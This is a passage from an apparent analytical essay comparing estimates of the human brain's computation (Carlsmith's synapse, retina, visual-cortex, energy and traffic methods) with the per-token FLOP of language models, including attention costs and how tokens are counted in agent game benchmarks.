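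A person playing an unfamiliar game is learning as well as using what they already know, so the estimate has to include the computation involved in changing the brain. Carlsmith considers this one of the least certain parts of the estimate. The simplest learning rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual training method for artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A model by Benna and Fusi (2016) gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new learning doesn't erase old memories, and may multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

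All of these fit within 100 FLOP per spike if the basic computation for each spike takes few FLOP. Some of the physical changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses sit) appeared or disappeared over two weeks. But slow changes may depend on quantities that the cell has to track continuously. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, also suggested to Carlsmith that learning may adjust individual ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses. An estimate based on spikes would then be too low.

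Barn owls locate prey partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, and neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds. If every synapse in a human brain needed an update every ten microseconds, the estimate for the whole brain would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But only a few specialised circuits may need such precision, in which case it would hardly affect the total.

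**Other cells and signals.** The brain has about as many glia, or non-neuronal cells, as neurons. Textbooks long described glia as cells that support neurons, but some also process information. In zebrafish, one type accumulates evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and then triggers a change in behaviour. Still, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and even assigning each glial cell as much computation as a neuron would at most double the total estimate.

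Electrical synapses, which connect two cells directly, pass signals continuously, so a program may have to update them at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, they would require more computation than all the chemical synapses unless they were about 1,000 times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts treat their role as minor, which is weaker evidence than he has for dismissing glia.

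### What could lower the estimate

The brain may use many neurons where a computer could use a few numbers. A single neuron is unreliable, and a group can represent a quantity more dependably. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) describe local networks of thousands of neurons whose activity varies in only about ten independent ways. If only those quantities matter, a digital computer could store them directly. Carlsmith writes that with more time he would have looked into this possibility first.

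He applies the same method to a graphics processor, the V100, to show how far off an estimate based on counting parts can be. The V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

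Whether the brain estimate is inflated in the same way depends on how much of an operation each synapse performs. A single transistor does only a tiny part of an addition. If a synapse likewise does a tiny part of some larger operation, the estimate could be far too high, but if it does the work of a whole addition, the estimate needs little reduction. We can't determine which is true from the chip example. Carlsmith also warns that the method can give too low an estimate if the chosen level of detail leaves out something the task needs.

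Some parts of the brain may exist only because of the limits evolution worked under. A brain has to grow from a small genome, maintain itself, run on little energy and use slow components. Byrnes argues that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for the slow speed at which neurons transmit signals. Some people born without a cerebellum have only mild intellectual impairments, though others are severely affected. The cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons but probably a much smaller share of its synapses, so leaving it out would save less computation than the neuron count alone implies.

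Carlsmith finds the reasons to lower the estimate more persuasive than the reasons to raise it. He adds that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

### The case for 10¹⁴, and the problem of sparse activity

Byrnes goes further and calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". His estimate is narrower, covering the computation needed to run, not train, an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He can therefore leave out abilities such as smell, and he assumes that engineers have had a few years to make the program efficient after learning to build it.

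He starts with Carlsmith's formula and takes 10¹⁴ synapses. He prefers a rate of 0.1 spikes per second to 1 but allows for both, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second. He allows one FLOP per spike, citing a model in which synapses and dendrites do little more than the logical operations AND and OR. He then divides the result by perhaps 100, because a sensible program would carry out the brain's algorithm directly without simulating neurons. That leaves 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, so his bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is 100 to 1,000 times higher than this estimate.

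Byrnes says he does not justify the size of the last factor, but he offers analogies. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes vastly longer. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly took a PC running at 3 gigahertz, about 1,000 times the console's speed. But in the 1990s, imperfect imitations ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs, about eight times the console's speed.

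The analogies support a reduction, but the console example alone is consistent with a factor of anywhere from 8 to 1,000. Without any reduction, 10¹⁴ is the top of Byrnes's range and leaves no margin for learning or complicated dendrites. The bound is therefore conservative only if simulating neurons takes more computation than is needed to do what they do.

Byrnes points out that 10¹⁴ is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, and gives a 75% chance that a PC with this card could run such an AI at human speed. The main objection is that the card reaches its top speed only on certain kinds of arithmetic. It can read about 10¹² bytes per second from memory, so to reach top speed it has to perform about 80 operations per byte. It can do this when multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, because it can use each number many times.

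Brain activity is sparse. Each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, and few of them fire at any moment. A commenter on the post argued that this leaves two ways to run a brain-like network on such cards, both expensive:

- **Fill the gaps with zeros.** The card treats the connections as dense blocks. With at least ten times as many entries as real synapses, and 100 updates a second, this takes 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
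- **Process only the spikes that arrive.** This takes just 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but the card has to read about one byte for each spike. That requires 10¹⁴ bytes per second, as much as 100 cards can read.

Byrnes replies that an AI doesn't have to copy the brain's layout. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read in full 100 times a second. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. The card's memory can't hold that much, and even if it could, the card could read it all only ten times a second. Byrnes kept his overall estimate, partly because people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any one time.

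The commenter replied that a network that stores its knowledge in fewer parameters has to use all of them at every step, whereas a large, sparse network can use only the few it needs. Byrnes doubts that the brain saves much computation this way. He roughly estimates that the language areas of the cortex use about ten times as much computation on a thought lasting 0.3 seconds as GPT-3, a 2020 language model, uses for one forward and backward pass. The comparison assumes that the two are similar amounts of thinking, which is little more than a guess.

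The objection is a good reason to doubt that one gaming PC would be enough. It doesn't refute the figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, because such estimates ignore memory limits and count only the arithmetic that the task needs. But it does show that comparisons with language models are inconsistent, because the usual count for a model includes every multiplication by an active parameter, even when the number it is multiplied by is zero. Counting the brain's idle synapses in the same way, every millisecond, would make its figure at least 100 times higher than the 10¹⁵ that the Planned Obsolescence post uses.

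## Estimating the brain's computation from its abilities, energy use and wiring

Estimates built from synapses and spikes depend on knowing which details of a neuron matter. The method Carlsmith calls functional avoids that question by taking a machine that already does the job of some part of the brain, counting the machine's FLOP/s, and scaling up to the whole brain. He also considers the limits set by the brain's energy supply and the amount of communication between its neurons.

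### Moravec's retina

The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, is among the best-understood parts of the nervous system. Its output leaves through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put the retina's speed at about ten images per second and the cost of one detection in a robot vision program at about 100 computer instructions:

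1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain using their relative size. The 1998 text compares volumes and makes the brain 100,000 times as large. Another version, quoted by the Foresight Institute, compares weights. A brain of 1,500 grams is 75,000 times as heavy as the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina. This gives 7.5 × 10¹³ instructions per second, or roughly 10¹⁴. If an instruction is equivalent to about one FLOP, this estimate is within the synapse-based range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

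The first weak step is assuming that the robot program does the retina's job. The retina also does things that Moravec's 100 instructions don't cover. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to huge changes in light over a day, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

More recent models are built to predict the signals that ganglion cells send. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses, close to the limit of 0.8 set by how reliably the cells respond. The network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one second of output from one cell, but most of that computation is in its first layer, which many cells can share. Carlsmith divides the computation among 2,500 cells,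 which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole retina. If he had divided it among ten cells, a typical number for an experiment, the estimate for the whole retina would have been 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A similar calculation for a network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

These figures are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's. Part of the gap may come from the functions he left out, but predicting exact spikes is also harder than finding edges. Carlsmith suspects that the networks are larger than the retina's job requires. He points out that an image classifier can name the object in each of ten larger, full-colour pictures per second using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network uses on a black-and-white patch of 50 × 50 pixels.

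The second weak step is scaling up. The result depends on what one assumes computation is proportional to:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network's 10¹³ | From the primate network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Weight or volume | 4 × 10³–10⁵ | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
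| Synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹–10²⁰ |

Moravec preferred to compare the retina and the brain by weight and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has written on simulating whole brains, objected that the two tissues are built too differently for such a comparison and preferred to count neurons. The retina's weight is also in doubt. Sarpeshkar (2010) puts it at 0.4 grams, 20 times Moravec's figure. Using that weight would reduce Moravec's estimate for the brain to about 4 × 10¹² instructions per second.

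These ratios are of little use if the rest of the brain computes differently from the retina. The retina has fewer connections and less feedback than the cortex, and it probably changes less with experience, which is especially relevant to learning a new game. These differences could make the estimates too low. Moravec argued that the estimates could also be too high, because vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several of the retina experts Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. But the resulting estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is compatible with almost any view of how much the brain computes.

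### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The same method can start from the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The network's top five guesses include the correct label 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed.

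Getting from there to a whole brain takes two more numbers:

brain's FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ × (extra computation needed to match people fully) / (share of the brain that does the task)

Carlsmith assumes that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and that classifying pictures takes up only part of its capacity:

| Case | Share of the brain | Extra computation | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
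| Low | 0.1%–1% | 10 times | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 0.01%–0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.003%–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

Experiments give the comparison some support. Networks trained only to label pictures predict activity in the visual cortex well, and some of their units respond to the same edges and curves as neurons there. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used such a network to predict activity in monkeys' V1, the first cortical area to process vision. The network accounted for 52% of the variation that the pictures could explain.

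Much of V1's activity has little to do with the picture, though. Of the 307 neurons recorded, only about half had more than 15% of their variation explained by what the monkey saw, and the average for that half was 28%. Multiplying one half by 28% and by 50% suggests that the network captures about 7% of what V1 is doing. Carlsmith's high case uses 1%, so replacing that with 7% would lower the estimate about sevenfold. But variation explained is only a loose guide to how much computation the network and V1 share.

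The classifier also falls short of human vision. On ObjectNet, a set of pictures designed to be less predictable than the usual test sets, such networks' performance dropped by 40% to 45%. People can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, as well as individual objects such as a particular mug. Carlsmith's factor of 10 roughly covers the finer detail that the optic nerve carries, and his factor of 100 matches a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar pictures. He says he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air". The choice of visual task matters just as much. EfficientDet-D7, a network that also finds where each object is, needs 300 times as many FLOP per picture as EfficientNet-B2.

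These estimates also depend partly on how efficient engineers have made the machine used for comparison. Using ResNet-152, the older classifier mentioned earlier that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture, would make every figure in the table ten times higher.

Carlsmith's biggest worry is that "the share of the brain that does the task" may not be well defined. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A brain can also do far more work on a task than the task requires. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer can do it with one FLOP. Recognising food and predators is a fairer test because evolution shaped the brain for those tasks.

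Carlsmith therefore treats the comparison between EfficientNet-B2 and V1 as only weak evidence that the synapse-based range is not far too low. If the brain needed much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, EfficientNet-B2 would have to use only about 0.1% of the computation of a model that does 1% of V1's work, which he would find surprising. Comparisons using other tasks give even lower estimates. Drexler (2019) compared a speech-recognition system with 0.1% of the brain and a translation system with 1%, which gives about 10¹² and 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

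### What 20 watts allows

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum to the energy needed to erase information. Erasing a bit means forcing it into one state, such as 0, whatever it was before. Two possible pasts then lead to the same present, so the device has fewer possible states and its entropy falls. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, usually as heat. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy per bit:

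E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Since a watt is one joule per second, the brain can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

The brain spends perhaps 40% of its energy on maintenance rather than signalling, but allowing for this would lower the limit by less than a factor of two.

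This limit applies to erasures, not FLOP, but ordinary computer arithmetic does erase bits. A computer that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, loses the information about which two numbers it added. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, so 20 watts would allow at most 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. Efficient designs for digital multiplication erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ per second.

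But a computer that keeps the 58 along with the 81 can recover the 23 by subtraction, so it has erased nothing. In principle, a computer can do any computation in reversible steps like this one, with a manageable increase in time and memory. If the brain worked this way, it could do a lot of useful computation while erasing very little, and we could infer almost nothing from Landauer's principle about how many FLOP a computer needs to match it.

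To turn the limit into a bound on FLOP/s, one has to assume that

1. each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or at least uses as much energy as erasing one, and
2. one FLOP is enough to replace such an operation.

The first assumption looks safe for the parts of the brain that researchers understand. A single spike in the cortex uses more than 10¹⁰ times Landauer's minimum but carries little information. Brains are also warm and noisy, and they rely on molecules drifting, which always increases entropy. The physicist Jess Riedel adds that perception consists largely of throwing information away. The brain has to reduce the trillions of photons that reach the eye to a decision such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thinks some processes in the brain could be close to reversible, but he sees no sign of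 biology doing what engineers in his field are trying to do.

The second assumption is harder to check, because a process that takes a cell little energy might take many FLOP to imitate. Carlsmith suggests looking for biological systems that do useful computation worth more than one FLOP while using less energy than Landauer's minimum. Finding one would invalidate the bound.

A stricter limit comes from the brain's use of ATP, the molecule that gives cells most of their energy, rather than from Landauer's principle. Each ATP molecule releases about 36 times Landauer's minimum, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of them per second. If useful work equivalent to one FLOP takes at least one molecule, the brain does at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, is very confident that it takes at least ten molecules, which would lower the limit to about 2 × 10¹⁹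 FLOP/s.

These bounds matter for the highest synapse-level estimate, the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s that comes from imitating every neuron with a seven-layer network. That figure is below the Landauer bound but ten times the first ATP bound. Either the network does far more arithmetic than is needed to reproduce what a neuron does, or a neuron does the equivalent of more than one FLOP per molecule of ATP. Carlsmith and several of the experts he consulted think the second is unlikely. The bounds don't constrain estimates around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because even the strictest bound is thousands of times higher.

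### Traffic between neurons

A computer with fast processors is still slow if data can't reach them in time. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that a brain's communication is easier to measure than its computation, because spikes carry most long-distance messages and researchers can count them. It uses a supercomputer benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which times a computer as it searches a large random network of points (nodes) joined by links (edges).

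AI Impacts treats the brain's neurons as nodes and its synapses as edges, and counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversal. Its estimate of 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ such spikes per second is therefore also the brain's score in traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia, the best computer on the benchmark in late 2014, scored 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, its computation would be about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

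Christiano's version compares the brain with the V100 graphics chip. He allows about 10 bits per spike and makes a rough estimate of how much data neurons send:

| | V100 | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance traffic, bytes per second | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |
| Long-distance traffic, bytes per second | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| Computation, FLOP/s | 10¹⁴ | unknown |

The chip moves 10 to 300 times as much data as the brain. If evolution and the chip's designers balanced computation and data movement similarly, the brain should perform no more than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But comparing memory suggests that the brain performs more computation than the chip. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores as much data as 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

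The method gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when the brain is compared with a graphics chip, and at least 100 times as much when it is compared with supercomputers. The results differ because engineers choose how much arithmetic to provide for each byte moved, and that ratio varies with a machine's purpose and has changed over time. John Gustafson, then a director at Intel Labs, said that vendors had made high-precision arithmetic so fast that its speed predicted almost nothing about performance on the full range of applications. If so, the supercomputers had more arithmetic than most tasks could use, and applying their ratio to the brain would make the estimate too high.

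Each node in the benchmark's network has about 32 links, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing connections. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. AI Impacts also leaves out communication inside neurons, so it could be undercounting the brain's traffic. Carlsmith says he has not vetted either version and puts little weight on them.

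### How Carlsmith combines the evidence

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. He bases these overall probabilities mostly on the synapse-based estimates. Evidence from the visual cortex makes him slightly more confident that those estimates are not far too low, and the energy arguments are his strongest grounds for ruling out very high figures.

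These probabilities express Carlsmith's confidence and don't come from an experiment or statistical model, so someone else could choose different numbers from the same evidence. He says that neuroscience has no consensus on the question and that the experts he interviewed were not a representative sample. He suspects that how he found them favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

The two statements are also imprecise. "More likely than not" could mean 55% or 85%. At 55%, there would be a 45% chance that the brain's tasks need more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with most of that probability between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹. The 10¹⁵ figure is therefore highly uncertain.

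The methods share several inputs, so their agreement is less convincing than it would be if they were independent. The supercomputer comparison and the synapse-based range both start from a count of spikes, but the comparison uses 500 to 600 FLOP per spike instead of Carlsmith's 1 to 100. Any error in the number of synapses or the firing rate affects both estimates equally. The functional method uses counts of neurons or synapses to scale up. The brain's energy supply, which limits erasures, is also the best evidence for the low firing rate in the synapse-based estimate. Many of the experts advised Carlsmith on several methods, and he chose the uncertain factors himself, knowing the other methods' results.

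Later writers who repeat the range don't add independent support either. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) takes its range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP for one second of brain activity from Carlsmith's report.

The ranges are also so wide that they were almost bound to overlap. The retina estimates alone cover eight orders of magnitude. The visual cortex estimate is the most independent check on the synapse-based range because it starts from a working machine, but it agrees with that range only after two large guesses. The energy argument is independent in a more useful way, because it doesn't require knowing which parts of a neuron matter, but it gives only an upper limit.

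| Method | FLOP/s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses and spikes | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | Nobody knows how much detail a model of a neuron needs |
| Retina, from Moravec's robot vision | 10¹²–10¹⁵ | Covers only edges and motion |
| Retina, from networks that predict spikes | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ | The networks may be much larger than necessary |
| Visual cortex, from image classifiers | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ | The share of the brain and the gap to human vision are guesses |
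| Energy, one FLOP per erased bit | at most 7 × 10²¹ | Useful operations need not erase bits |
| Energy, one FLOP per ATP molecule | at most 2 × 10²⁰ | Imitating a cheap process in a cell may take many FLOP |
| Traffic, compared with a graphics chip | at most 10¹⁴ | Comparing memory instead gives a far higher figure |
| Traffic, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ | The brain may need less arithmetic per message |

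## What a frontier model computes for each token

A language model is a set of arithmetic instructions, so nobody has to guess which of its details matter to the computation. If the developer publishes the design, anyone can count the FLOP it takes to produce a token.

### Two FLOP per active parameter

Most of a model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. To get each number in the new list, the computer multiplies every number in the old list by its own parameter and adds up the products. Suppose the old list is 2, 5, 1 and the parameters for one output are 0.5, 1 and 3:

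2 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 9

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication, and the computer makes one addition to put the product into a running total. Three parameters therefore need six FLOP, and the same holds for a matrix of any size:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The rule leaves out small steps, such as rescaling a list of numbers between two matrix multiplications. These steps take a few operations per number, while multiplying by a matrix in a large model takes thousands.

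DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. A forward pass therefore needs

2 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ = 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

Using the total by mistake would give a figure 18 times too high. The two counts differ so much because V3 is a mixture of experts. Each layer has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model picks a few of them for each token.

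DeepSeek published enough detail about V4-Pro, a 2026 model, to check its active parameter count by hand. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 61 layers with 385 experts each. For each token, every layer runs one fixed expert and six chosen from the other 384. Each expert has three 7,168 × 3,072 matrices, or about 66 million parameters in total.

| | Experts per layer | Expert parameters in 61 layers |
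|---|---|---|
| Stored | 385 | 1.55 trillion |
| Used for one token | 7 | 28 billion |

Most of the other active parameters prepare and combine the numbers for attention, the step in which a model uses earlier text. They bring V4-Pro's totals to DeepSeek's official figures of 1.6 trillion parameters stored and 49 billion active, which gives 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but uses 1.3 times as much arithmetic per token. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, uses 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

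### Attention

The 2-FLOP rule gives the same count however much text came before a token, but attention takes more computation as that text gets longer. In each layer of a standard model, every token gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The computer compares the new token's query with each earlier token's key to measure how relevant that token is. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The keys and values stay in memory, in the KV cache, so the computer doesn't have to recompute them, but it still has to go through all of them for each new token.

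If the lists are *d* numbers long, comparing a query with one key takes *d* multiplications and about *d* additions. Adding the weighted value takes the same again. With *n* earlier tokens and *L* layers,

attention FLOP per token ≈ 4 × n × d × L.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because it is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. It has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so attention takes

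4 × 16,384 × 126 ≈ 8.3 million FLOP

for each earlier token. The parameters take 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP however long the text is. With 1,000 earlier tokens, attention adds only 1% to this, but at about 98,000 tokens it takes as much arithmetic as the parameters do.

Long games easily reach such lengths. In its card-game benchmark, Epoch AI normally lets a model's context grow to 250,000 tokens before compaction. At that length, a model built like Llama (which can't take that much input) would do two and a half times as much arithmetic for attention as for its parameters. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the total arithmetic for attention, because there are twice as many tokens and each attends to twice as many earlier tokens on average.

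Newer designs avoid most of this work. In about half of V4-Pro's layers, the model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small scoring step rates all the entries, and the model computes full attention over only the 1,024 with the highest scores. The remaining layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged, which preserves the detail of recent text.

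The dimensions that DeepSeek published give these approximate costs, in units of 10¹¹ FLOP per token:

| Earlier tokens | Llama, parameters | Llama, attention | V4-Pro, parameters | V4-Pro, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 | beyond its limit | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At 100,000 tokens, attention adds about 30% to the computation per token in V4-Pro, compared with 100% in Llama. At a million tokens, it still takes twice as much computation as V4-Pro's parameters, mostly because the scoring step rates 250,000 entries in half of the layers. DeepSeek reports that at that length V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as an earlier model, V3.2. This would put V3.2 at about 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP per token, roughly 15 times what the 2-FLOP rule gives for V3's 37 billion active parameters.

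The 2-FLOP rule is accurate enough on its own for short games, but for long games one also needs to know how the model handles attention. The standard formula can overestimate or underestimate attention compute. For V4-Pro, the merging would make the formula's estimate too high, but the width of the queries would push it too low, because the formula assumes that the queries in a layer are as wide in total as the model itself, and in V4-Pro they are nine times wider.

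### Models whose size is secret

Developers don't publish parameter counts for the leading closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so their computation per token has to be estimated. Outsiders guess that the largest have about 5 to 10 trillion parameters in total. Computation per token depends on how many of those are active, which requires a second guess. V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token and V4-Pro uses 3.1%. If the guess about total size is right and the largest closed models fall in the same range, they have about 150 to 550 billion active parameters and need between 3 × 10¹¹ and 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP per token, not counting attention.

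The Planned Obsolescence figure of 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token corresponds to 200 billion active parameters, which is plausible, though towards the lower end of this range. A closed model could also be sparser than DeepSeek's, which would make the whole range too high.

People usually estimate a model's size from its speed or its price. Speed limits the number of active parameters because the chips have to read them from memory to produce a token. Suppose a group of chips can read 40 trillion bytes per second and a user sees 100 tokens per second. The chips can then read at most 400 billion bytes per token, so at one byte per parameter the model has at most 400 billion active parameters.

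The user can observe only the 100 tokens per second. The number of chips running the model and the number of bytes per parameter are usually also secret. V4-Pro stores most of its experts' parameters in half a byte each. Some systems also draft several tokens ahead and check them together, so reading the parameters once produces more than one token.

Speed also depends on how busy the machine is. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes test results that the industry group MLCommons published for one of NVIDIA's newest systems. Each user got 161 tokens per second when the system handled five requests at once, but only 32 when it handled 1,536. An outsider estimating the model's size from its speed could therefore get a figure about five times larger at a busy time than at a quiet one.

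One way to estimate a closed model's active parameters is to compare its price per token with that of an open model of known size. If the closed model costs ten times as much, it may have about ten times as many active parameters. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to distrust this estimate. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. A closed model has only one seller, who can charge a larger markup and cut the price when a rival appears.

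Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For scores between 40% and 60%, the cost of using closed models dropped suddenly, but the cost for open models did not. They suspect that competition caused the drop. If so, someone who inferred size from price might have wrongly concluded that the closed models had become much smaller.

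A guess at a model's compute per token based on its speed or price could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computation, where Carlsmith's range alone covers a factor of 10,000.

### Which tokens to count

A total for a whole game also requires a token count, and this can cause a bigger error than not knowing the model's size. Take an invented game of 200 moves. On each move, the model receives a 400-token description of the screen, writes 500 tokens of private reasoning and sends a 100-token reply. The harness keeps all of this text and includes it in the input for the next move. One can count the tokens in several ways:

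| What one counts | Tokens | FLOP at V4-Pro's rate, without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Visible replies only | 20,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| All new text, once | 200,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Replies, reasoning and 5% of all input | 1.1 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Replies, reasoning and all input on every move | 20.1 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The highest count is a thousand times the lowest, for the same model playing the same game.

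Counting only visible replies undercounts the computation, because the computer also carries out a forward pass for every token of private reasoning and every new token of input. Processing input is faster than generating output because the computer can process many input tokens in parallel, but each input token takes about as much arithmetic as an output token.

The history is the hard part to account for, because an agent's accumulated tokens become the input to its next step, as Koparkar (2026) explains in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. Koparkar also cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. In the invented game, the input over 200 moves adds up to almost 20 million tokens, but only 80,000 of them are new descriptions of the screen. The rest is text the model has already read or written.

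If the server has kept the keys and values for that text, it doesn't need to run the text through the parameters again. The old text then adds only to the attention computation for the new tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed real sessions of programming agents to test AI hardware, and more than 95% of the input could come from such a cache. The 5% in the table comes from this result. With a perfect cache, the server would run only the game's 200,000 tokens of new text through the parameters.

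Real servers sometimes fall well short of that because they run out of memory. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran V4-Pro for 512 agent sessions at once on an eight-chip machine. When the machine could use only the chips' own memory, 60% of its work on input was reprocessing text from earlier in the session. Adding shared storage for old keys and values multiplied its token output per chip-hour by 3.7.

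The best way to compare a model's computation with a person's is to count all new text once. Reprocessing old text adds arithmetic but no thinking, because it gives the model the same keys and values it had before. Whether old text is reprocessed depends on how full the server is, not on how the model plays.

When the harness changes the history, the server can't reuse the cache for any text after the change, because each token's keys and values depend on all the text before it. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness drops the oldest messages once the history gets too long. After that point, the server would have to reprocess most of the remaining history each time another message drops out. Compaction takes less computation, because the model has to read only the new summary, once. A fair total includes this extra computation, because it comes from the way the model plays.

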